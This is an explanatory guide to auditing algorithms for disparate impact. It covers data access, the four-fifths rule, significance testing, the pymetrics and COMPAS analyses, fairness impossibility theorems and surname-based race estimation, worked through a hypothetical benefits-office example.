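Collecting data without permission avoids the negotiation but may expose the investigator to a lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* lists four common techniques: examining code, crowdsourcing data from users, scraping, and creating fake accounts (sock puppets). In the US, investigators using these techniques have worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but breaching a site's terms of service can still lead to a contract claim, and copying training data can raise copyright questions.

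A legal threat alone may stop an investigator who cannot afford a court case. The research group AlgorithmWatch ended its investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta, Instagram's owner. Consumer Reports wants legal safe harbours for good-faith research in particular cases. Until those exist, an investigator should have a lawyer read the terms of service before collecting anything and should collect no more personal data than the investigation requires. Testing a public benefits system with invented claims is even riskier, because a false claim may itself be a crime.

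### When the records arrive in poor condition

An agency that agrees to help may still send a small sample, remove columns, or supply artificial records to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to find out which of these changes mislead an auditor.

The researchers used two public US datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. For each dataset, the researchers made 100 random splits, each time training the model on 70% of the records and keeping the other 30% for the audit.

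The auditor only had to compare two racial groups. For parole, the measure was the difference in the share of each group predicted to reoffend. For insurance, it was the average of the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identified insured people and the gap in how often it wrongly marked uninsured people as insured. Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also created large-gap versions by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other.

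The simulated auditor had one of three kinds of access:

- **Scenario A:** only group totals, showing how many predictions of each kind were right or wrong.
- **Scenario B:** individual records with the model's outputs, or with permission to query the model.
- **Scenario C:** individual records without outputs. The auditor knew the type of model and its settings, and had to train a copy.

The researchers then degraded the data in five ways, one at a time.

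| Change to the data | Scenarios | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer records | A, B, C | Right on average, but widely scattered below 1,000 records |
| Missing columns, least important first | B, C | Large gaps shrank towards zero |
| Missing values in the disadvantaged group's records only | B, C | False gaps appeared where there was parity; large gaps shrank a little |
| Random noise added to totals | A | Little harm, unless the noise was heavy or the sample small |
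| Synthetic records in place of real ones | B, C | Gaps shrank or disappeared |

Small samples could even reverse the finding. Where the true gap was 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 made the model appear to disadvantage white parolees when it actually disadvantaged Black ones. For one fixed model, a standard calculation puts the error rates from sampling alone at roughly 1% and 5%. The simulation's rates were probably higher because it also retrained the model for each split and resampled the records. An auditor should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the sample in hand rather than treat 1,000 records as a safe minimum.

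Missing columns are a problem when the auditor has to run the records through the model. The auditor may not know that a column is missing, because the vendor may never have published the model's inputs. If the data already includes the model's output from the time of the decision, removing other columns doesn't change the gap. The clinic should therefore insist on the original flags or scores, even if it has to give up other columns to get them.

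Scenario C was as reliable as Scenario B when both had the same number of records for the comparison. But training the copy used 70% of the auditor's data. In the parole case, the auditor needed about 160% more records to bring at least 90% of estimates within the range that the full data gave. The simulation also assumed that the auditor knew the model's type and settings and had data resembling the original training data. A vendor that withholds outputs is unlikely to provide all of this.

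#### Why noisy totals worked

The noise came from differential privacy, a method that adds a random amount to each published count to hide whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called the privacy budget, written ε, controls the amount. In the version Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise averages 1/ε people per count, so a smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy.

Suppose the benefits office publishes the number of minority recipients flagged, and the true count is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. With ε = 0.5, the published count will typically be off by about 2 people, which hardly changes the rate. With ε = 0.05, it will typically be off by about 20, giving a rate of about 19% or 21%, still far from the majority's 10%. With ε = 0.01, the typical error is about 100 people, so the rate could easily appear as 15% or 25%.

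The noise stays the same size however small the group is. If 8 people in a subgroup of 40 were flagged, an error of 20 would make the figure useless. In the simulations, samples above 5,000 could give reliable results at ε = 0.05, but samples of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5. Someone who wants to compare, say, older minority women with everyone else should ask for a larger ε or for individual records.

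#### Why synthetic data hid disparities

Synthetic data consists of records that a program invents after learning patterns from real ones. A disparity is a link between group membership and outcome, and a generator can lose that link while getting everything else roughly right. At the benefits office, 20% of recipients belong to the minority and the software flags 12% of all recipients. A synthetic file could reproduce both figures and still show 12% of each group flagged, even if the real rates differ. Generators can also drop unusual records, which are more likely to belong to minorities.

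Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. With one of them, PrivBayes, the estimates indicated parity whether the true gap was small or large. The other three distinguished somewhat between small and large gaps but understated them. The researchers created the large gaps by reassigning people's race, so these cases are a weak guide to how much the generators would understate a real large disparity. But the generators also failed on the unaltered data. For the three with tabulated figures, no more than 8% of estimates fell within the correct range.

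*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) concludes in its plain-language summary that people should take a disparity seriously even if the data behind it is imperfect, since incomplete data tends to hide disparities. This is a reasonable general rule, but an auditor should first check whether one group has more missing values, because this created false gaps in the paper's own simulations.

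They also recommend that organisations at least publish group totals, in addition to giving auditors individual records. Totals limit auditors to groups chosen in advance and reveal little about causes. One compromise is to let auditors analyse the real records on a secure system without taking them away. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions and compared only two groups at a time. Its auditors also always knew people's race and true outcomes, whereas many real auditors know neither.

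### The Dutch childcare-benefit inquiry

Group totals can be enough to change the course of a legal case. The Dutch tax authority used several methods to select recipients of childcare benefit for checks, and it pursued repayment so harshly that small mistakes could have severe consequences. Dozens of people complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the authority had targeted them because of their foreign origin, but they had little evidence. According to the institute's summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the decision letters did not mention origin, and even people who saw their files could not tell what had prompted the checks.

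The institute therefore asked the tax authority for data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). Its full report, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), counts people as having a foreign origin if they had a foreign or second nationality or had immigrated since 1989. It then compares how often the authority selected each group.

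In 2014 the risk model, an algorithm that scored applications, selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33% of those of Dutch origin. The report gives the difference as 8.39 times, but that is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of selection in one group by the odds in the other. Dividing the percentages gives about 8.2. The two measures are close when selection is rare and differ more when it is common. For all forms of checking together, the percentages were 21.38% and 11.03%, a ratio of 1.9, while the odds ratio was 2.19. Readers of an audit should check which measure it uses.

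The institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The gap was smaller for routine checks before the final award, but the institute counted it because it appeared in both years. At this stage the institute did not have to prove intent or explain the gap, so it did not need the risk model's formula. The tax authority then had to prove, in each complaint, that it had not discriminated.

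Zaccour and colleagues cite this inquiry as an example of Scenario A, though they describe it as a comparison by gender. The institute actually requested data on each person, and used it to check that sex, type of childcare and number of children did not explain the gap. But the finding depends only on percentages, which the authority could have supplied as aggregate figures.

Nobody could have identified the cause from totals. The Dutch data-protection authority had separately found that the risk model gave higher scores to people who had only a foreign nationality, which looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact. The institute may also have missed some cases or wrongly included others, because it had to search free-text notes in which officials recorded whether they thought a person had acted with intent or gross negligence.

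### A proposed right to resubmit one's own case

The routes above take time and mostly depend on someone else's cooperation. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting people test the decision instead. Someone who received an adverse decision could ask within 30 days for access to a test version of the system, change details of their case and see whether the result changed. The test version would have to run the same model version that made the original decision. Each person could make up to 50 queries, which would return scores and percentiles but nothing about the model's internals.

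In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. An applicant could appeal if a change moved the score across the pass mark or shifted it by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts could also count if the score was near the pass mark, or if at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but Maria would not automatically get the job.

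Stewart's proposal would give people direct evidence within days or weeks, without a lawsuit. It might help the benefits clinic less, because Stewart would allow testing of fraud detection systems only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives, to stop people from learning how to evade the systems.

The supporting data come from 168 legal and regulatory cases between 2012 and 2025. Among resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, or 93%. People without such evidence succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference in either group.

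These figures do not show that access helps claimants win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers tend to take cases they can prove and that judges may grant disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general, so a strong case was more likely to count as one with access. One person did all the coding, and only 11 resolved cases lacked access. Access also did not help claimants in six lawsuits against online platforms, because US law shields platforms from liability for much of what users post.

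Nobody has tested the proposed right itself. The successful claimants mostly had documents, data or patterns in outputs rather than a portal for resubmitting a case. A vendor could make the test version behave better than the real one. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for cheating. Returning scores instead of yes-or-no answers may also help a little. In simulations by Goyal and colleagues, seeing the raw score improved detection of swapped answers by 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

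Even with an accurate portal, Maria would learn only that her graduation year lowered her score. Disparate impact depends on whether older applicants fare worse as a group, so an organisation would have to pool many people's tests or obtain the employer's records to detect it.

### Choosing a method for the access available

In a paired test, the auditor submits cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the results. A surrogate model is a model the auditor builds to imitate a system that outsiders can't inspect.

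| What the auditor has | Feasible method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and interviews | Form a hypothesis and request records | They cannot give a rate for the whole population |
| Volunteers' own data | Compare outcomes with an earlier rule or period | People who suffered losses may be more likely to join |
| Totals by group and stage | Compare rates and find the stage where the gap widens | The auditor has to trust the count and cannot regroup people |
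| Individual records with outputs | Compare groups, including error rates if true outcomes are known | Small groups and one-sided missing values can mislead |
| Individual records without outputs | Train a surrogate model, if its type and settings are known | The copy may behave differently from the original |
| Permission to submit chosen cases | Run paired tests | Results show the effect of the changed detail, not the gap among real applicants |
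| Permission to query, plus realistic records | Run the records through the system and compare groups | A missing input can hide a large gap |
| Model internals, logs or design documents | Examine components separately and look for doctored answers | Confidentiality terms may restrict publication |
| Synthetic records only | Check that the analysis code runs | Any finding of parity is unreliable |

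## Measuring the disparity from records of decisions

Suppose the benefits office gives the legal-aid clinic its case records. According to these records, the office stopped payments for 120 of 2,000 minority recipients and 160 of 8,000 majority recipients. The formulas for comparing the groups are simple, but the result can depend on the clinic's choice of which outcome to count, which cases to pool and whom to compare.

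### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome:

selection rate = people in the group who got the favourable outcome ÷ everyone in the group whom the system assessed

The impact ratio compares this rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

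Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. At the benefits office, where the favourable outcome is keeping one's payments, 94% of minority recipients and 98% of majority recipients kept theirs. The impact ratio is 0.94 ÷ 0.98 = 0.96, well above the threshold, yet minority recipients lost their payments three times as often as majority recipients (6% against 2%).

The rule comes from hiring, and it works poorly when almost everyone gets the favourable outcome. If the majority's rate of stopped payments stayed at 2%, the minority's would have to exceed 21.6%, nearly eleven times as high, before the impact ratio fell below 0.8. For a rare harm, the ratio of the two groups' harm rates is more informative. But it can exaggerate a small difference, since a harm that affects two people in 100,000 in one group and one in 100,000 in the other has a ratio of 2. The clinic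 should publish both rates, so that readers can calculate whichever comparison they prefer, and should choose its main measure before seeing the data.

The choice of denominator matters as much. Caseworkers investigated 240 minority and 320 majority recipients, and the office stopped payments for half of each group, so a comparison of only the investigated recipients would show no disparity. That comparison is useful for judging the last stage, but it leaves out the flags and the caseworkers' choices, which determined who was investigated.

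The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' disparate impact framework conflicts with Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that rescission would not change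 Title VII itself. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a familiar benchmark, but it has only ever been a rule of thumb.

### Checking whether chance could explain the gap

Two groups that face the same risk will rarely have exactly the same results. The two-proportion z-test measures how large the gap is relative to the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √[ r(1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

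Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and r is the rate for both groups together. If the groups faced the same risk, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so analysts usually call the gap statistically significant when z is outside that range.

At the benefits office, r is 280 ÷ 10,000 = 0.028. The square root is about 0.0041, and z is 0.04 ÷ 0.0041, or about 9.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the disparity. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 3 runs from about 2.4 to 3.8. The interval is more useful to report than z because it shows how large the disparity could be.

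If the office had released only 200 records, with the same rates and the same mix of groups, z would have been about 1.4. The disparity would be just as large, but the clinic could not rule out chance. Because 6% of 40 people is not a whole number, in a real sample 2 of 40 minority recipients and 3 of 160 majority recipients might have lost payments. The z-test is unreliable with counts this low, so the clinic should use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly. It gives about 0.26, so chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the original rates, the clinic would need roughly 1,000 records.

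A non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence of equal treatment, and vendors sometimes have an incentive to overstate it. In a very large sample, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 500,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 50.5% give a z of 5, although the impact ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the difference serious. The usual US approach requires a gap to be both large and statistically significant.

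The test is useful even though the clinic has records for all 10,000 recipients. With complete records, there is no sampling error if the only question is what happened to these people. But some of this year's cases could easily have gone the other way, so the test helps us judge whether the office's process tends to produce a gap.

### Pooled results and results for each job

A vendor's software may serve hundreds of employers, and an audit can combine all of their applicants or examine each job separately. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs, with 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each. For a warehouse job, the software recommends 30 Black applicants and 50 white ones, an impact ratio of 0.6. For an office job, it recommends 60 Black applicants and 50 white ones. Combined, the selection rates are 45% and 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.9 and the vendor passes. But the office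 recommendations go to other people, so they don't help the Black applicants whom the software rejected for the warehouse job.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 20% for every group and another has a rate of 80% for every group. If three-quarters of Black applicants apply for the first job and three-quarters of white applicants apply for the second, the combined selection rates are 35% for Black applicants and 65% for white applicants.

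Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found the first of these problems in real data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics trains its models by comparing the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job with random profiles from its database. The software scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

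| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

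No group's pooled ratio is below 0.8, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers. When each position is tested separately, it counts as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. Of the positions tested, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 39,986, or 25.9%, of Black applicants' applications. Another 11,513 of these applications would have passed if Black applicants had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group.

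The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough race data, not of all 1,746. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions because the affected positions attracted more applicants than average. This is partly because the test detects a gap of a given size more easily where more people applied.

These findings are more surprising because pymetrics tries to remove disparities from its models before using them. Outside researchers whom it funded had inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The later study does not explain why disparities appeared anyway. The applicants may have differed from the people in the data pymetrics used for its checks.

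For most purposes, position-level results are better evidence than pooled results, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job and an applicant competes for one position at a time. But the 1,746 positions shared 555 models, so an engineer looking for a faulty model should combine the results from the positions that used it. Results pooled across all positions reveal little about any one employer or model, although New York City's audit law appears to allow vendors to pool them this way.

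#### Correcting for many tests

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. Even if the software treated all groups alike, about 5% of 772 tests, or 39, would show a significant gap in one direction or the other. Comparing each group with whichever group did best makes false alarms somewhat more likely, because the best group in a small sample often came out ahead by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control this. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if chance were the only cause. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by 0.05. The test with the largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, as do all tests with smaller p-values.

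For example, suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, and their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three positions count as significant. The fourth would pass an ordinary 5% test, but its p-value is above its limit of 0.04. On average, the procedure keeps false alarms to no more than about 5% of the positions it identifies.

The number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants was 136 of 772 (17.6%) without the correction and 82 with it. The corrected figure better describes the vendor as a whole. Someone who wants to know only about the job they applied for doesn't need to correct for the other 771, but an investigator who searches all 772 and presents only the worst one does.

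#### Missing race data and other limits

Pymetrics had no recorded race for 59.8% of applicants, because some employers did not let it ask and some applicants chose not to answer. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They did not try to estimate the missing race data because they did not have applicants' names.

They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who gave no race or positions with too little data. This is convincing for the number of people and positions affected, but less clear for the size of the gaps, which could be too large or too small if applicants who reported their race performed differently from those who did not. The data agreement mentions an "exit screen" that collected demographic details. If applicants saw it after playing the games, their impression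 of how well they had done could have influenced whether they answered.

The data run from December 2018 to December 2022, and another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, so they are evidence about the models of that period, not the current product. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule and the form's American race categories may not fit. The records end at the software's recommendation, so the researchers could not observe employers' final decisions. They argue that employers were very likely to reject anyone the software did not recommend, because each position drew 2,404 applications on average.

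#### What the research agreement allowed

The agreement between pymetrics and the researchers' university is a useful model for other auditors. The company had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could demand that the researchers remove confidential information, but it could not veto or edit the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problem during that time and have the paper mention its efforts.

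The agreement also had drawbacks. The researchers could use the data only for the agreed project, could not share it, and had to delete it when access ended at the end of 2025, so other researchers cannot check the results without getting the data from the company themselves. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

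#### Repeated rejection by the same vendor

Because the records follow people from one employer to another, they also show repeated rejection, a harm that no single employer's data could reveal. Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected about 42% of applicants independently, roughly 3% would have been. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models tend to produce similar results for the same person. Some employers also shared the same model.

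Correlation between employers' rejections makes disparate impact more serious where it exists, since people rejected by one employer's software may have fewer alternatives than they think. The correlation is not itself disparate impact, because measuring it does not involve comparing a protected group with others. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Applicants who applied to a realistic range of positions needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

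### Error rates and the dispute over COMPAS

Selection rates count everyone alike, whether or not the system was right about them. If the auditor knows what later happened to people, error rates can separate those whom the system judged correctly from those it misjudged. For a system that predicts something bad, such as fraud or a new crime, the definitions are:

false positive rate = people wrongly marked as risky ÷ everyone who did not do the thing predicted

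false negative rate = people wrongly marked as safe ÷ everyone who did

positive predictive value = people correctly marked as risky ÷ everyone marked as risky

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is the chance that someone who will not do what the system predicts gets a bad score. The positive predictive value is the chance that someone with a bad score will do what the system predicted.

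The best-known dispute about these measures concerns the COMPAS reoffending scores. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica matched the scores of pretrial defendants assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above, which the vendor calls medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. It counted defendants as having reoffended if they were arrested again within two years.

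| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 ÷ 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59.1% |

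ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

The vendor, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A medium or high score meant much the same for both races, because about 60% of Black people and about 60% of white people with such a score were arrested again. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score had about the same rate of new arrests regardless of race. Some also argued that the cut-off was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that large gaps in error rates remained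 at a cut-off of 7.

Both sides calculated their figures correctly from the same records. A third measure, the impact ratio, supports ProPublica's conclusion. 41% of Black defendants got a low score, compared with 65% of white defendants, so the ratio is 0.63. Chouldechova, however, considers equal selection rates hard to justify as a goal for predicting reoffending.

ProPublica also tried to account for other differences between Black and white defendants with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of race while holding other factors constant. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended, it reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. That figure is for the model's reference case, a man between 25 and 45 with no earlier crimes, and is based on an odds ratio of about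 1.6. The result depends on how the model treats the other factors, and later attempts to reconstruct COMPAS have challenged it.

ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important mistake in the files for two-year reoffending. Such mistakes are easy to make, because a person scored late in the study can count as a reoffender within weeks, but it takes two full years to establish that someone has not reoffended. If the analyst does not apply the same cut-off date to both groups, the file will contain too many reoffenders. That inflates the reoffending rate and the positive predictive value, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend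 and the second only among those who did.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement over COMPAS was unavoidable. Call the share of a group that reoffends its base rate, p. The false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV) are then linked by this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

We can see why with a group of N people, of whom p × N × (1 − FNR) are correctly marked as risky. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV people are wrongly marked as risky. Dividing the number wrongly marked by the (1 − p) × N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

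If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. If both groups had a positive predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%, their false positive rates would still be about 43% and 26%, and much of the gap ProPublica found would remain.

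Equalising the error rates also has a drawback. If both groups had a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%, a Black defendant with a medium or high score would have a 68% chance of a new arrest, compared with 56% for a white defendant. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

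- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive cases, such as reoffenders.
- **Balance for the positive class:** the people who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** the people who turn out to be negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

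A system can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or its predictions are perfect. It can approximately meet them only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid it.

A vendor cannot use the theorem to dismiss every disparity, because it establishes only that some gap must exist. The size of the gap depends partly on how well the system predicts. If a system had a positive predictive value of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the same base rates would produce false positive rates of about 11% and 6%. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had a positive predictive value of only 61% and a false negative rate of 37%, so its mistakes affected many more people.

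The consequences also depend on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives people with high scores the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If a medium or high score added 12 months, then among defendants in ProPublica's data who were not arrested again, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If the court used the same scores to offer drug treatment or help with housing, a high score might be an advantage.

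The base rates may also be misleading because they measure arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a system perfectly calibrated to arrests will reproduce that part.

A similar problem arises at the benefits office. The vendor could argue that investigations were equally justified in both groups, because half of those in each group led the office to stop payments. The clinic could answer that caseworkers investigated 6.4% of the minority recipients who kept their payments (120 of 1,880), but only 2.0% of the majority recipients who kept theirs (160 of 7,840).

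These figures don't give the true base rate of wrongful claims in each group, because the office finds more wrongful claims where it looks harder, and it investigated 12% of the minority but only 4% of the majority. The apparent rates of 6% in the minority and 2% in the majority would explain the conflict, but they are correct only if everyone the office did not investigate was entitled to their payments. To learn the true rates, the office would have to investigate a random sample from each group. Until it does, the clinic should base its case on the rates at which each group was flagged, investigated and cut off, which can be calculated without knowing who was entitled to payments.

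Differences in selection or harm rates between groups are the natural starting point for most disparate impact cases, because disparate impact is defined by outcomes. Error rates then help show whether the system gives bad scores to people who did nothing to deserve them. An auditor should report several measures with the underlying counts, and explain which one matters most for the decision and why.

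### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these measures require knowing each person's group, which many records omit. This information may become harder to find in the US. The EEOC wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that large employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). National Law Review reports that another EEOC proposal would drop the requirement to keep records that allow analysis of hiring procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

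Auditors can ask people directly, at least in a sample. If they cannot, the usual US method is to estimate race from surname and address, using census figures. Its full name is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

probability of a group ∝ share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in the area

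The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst divides each product by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a client's surname belong to the minority and 60% to the majority. Her district is home to 3% of all minority members and 1% of all majority members. The products are 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The probability that she belongs to the minority is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.006), or 67%.

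The method assumes that, within a group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. It can fail for people who took a spouse's name or were adopted. It also works less well for Black Americans than for groups with more distinctive surnames, because many Black and white Americans share surnames. For them, the estimate relies mostly on the address, so it tends to miss Black people in mostly white areas and to misidentify white people in mostly Black areas as Black.

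#### How the errors affect the result

One way to use the probabilities is to assign each person to their most likely group. This discards the uncertainty and can bias the estimated disparity in either direction. If mistakes are unrelated to outcomes, they mix the groups and make the disparity look smaller. But if the minority members the method misses live in better-off areas and fare better than the rest, leaving them out of the minority group can make the disparity look larger.

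Another way is to count each person partly in each group. Someone with a 67% probability of being a minority member counts as 0.67 of a minority member and 0.33 of a majority member. This method also tends to understate a disparity if minority members fare worse than majority members with the same surname and address.

Suppose the benefits office's records contained no group information, and its recipients lived in two districts. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that everyone in a district has the same estimated probability, and that the estimates are correct on average.

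| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Probability of belonging to the minority | 50% | 10% |
| Payments stopped | 100 (4%) | 180 (2.4%) |

The weighted number of minority recipients who lost payments is 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 180 = 68, out of 2,000, or 3.4%. For the majority it is 212 out of 8,000, or 2.65%. The disparity appears to be 0.75 percentage points, and the ratio is only 1.3.

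But the same table fits the office's true figures. If 6% of minority recipients and 2% of majority recipients lost payments in both districts, District A would have 75 + 25 = 100 stopped payments and District B would have 45 + 135 = 180. The true gap would then be 4 points, more than five times the weighted estimate. The table also fits an office that stops payments at 4% in District A and 2.4% in District B regardless of group, in which case the weighted estimate of 0.75 points would be correct.

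#### Giving a range instead

An auditor can find the upper figure without knowing anyone's group. Between the two districts, the rate of stopped payments differs by 1.6 percentage points and the probability of belonging to the minority differs by 40. Dividing 1.6 by 0.4 gives the upper figure of 4 percentage points. With many districts and surnames, the auditor can do the same calculation by regressing the outcome on the probability.

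The true gap lies between 0.75 and 4 points if two conditions hold. Among people with the same probability, minority members must on average lose payments at least as often as majority members. Within each group, people with higher probabilities must on average lose payments at least as often as people with lower ones. Researchers used such bounds to study racial disparities in US tax audits, because tax returns do not record race. Both conditions are plausible at the benefits office, but the clinic could test them only by learning which group some recipients actually belong to.

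Without these conditions, the possible range is much wider. Anywhere from none to all of the 280 people who lost payments could have belonged to the minority. The gap could therefore be anything from 14 points against the minority to 3.5 points against the majority, so the records alone would not show which group did worse. Asking a random sample of recipients which group they belong to would narrow this range more than a better formula would.

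The estimated probabilities also have to be accurate for the people in the records. Census figures describe the residents of an area, but benefit recipients may have a very different racial mix. Estimates that are accurate enough for comparing groups are still too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. An auditor should keep them separate from the case files so that nobody can use a guess about a client's race in handling her claim.

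### Small and intersecting groups

A system can treat women and minority members acceptably on average and still disadvantage minority women. Checking for this requires dividing the records into smaller groups, which makes the estimated rate for each group less certain. If the software flagged 8 of the 40 older minority women at the benefits office, the rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. The true rate could be close to the majority's 10%, or it could be more than three times that.

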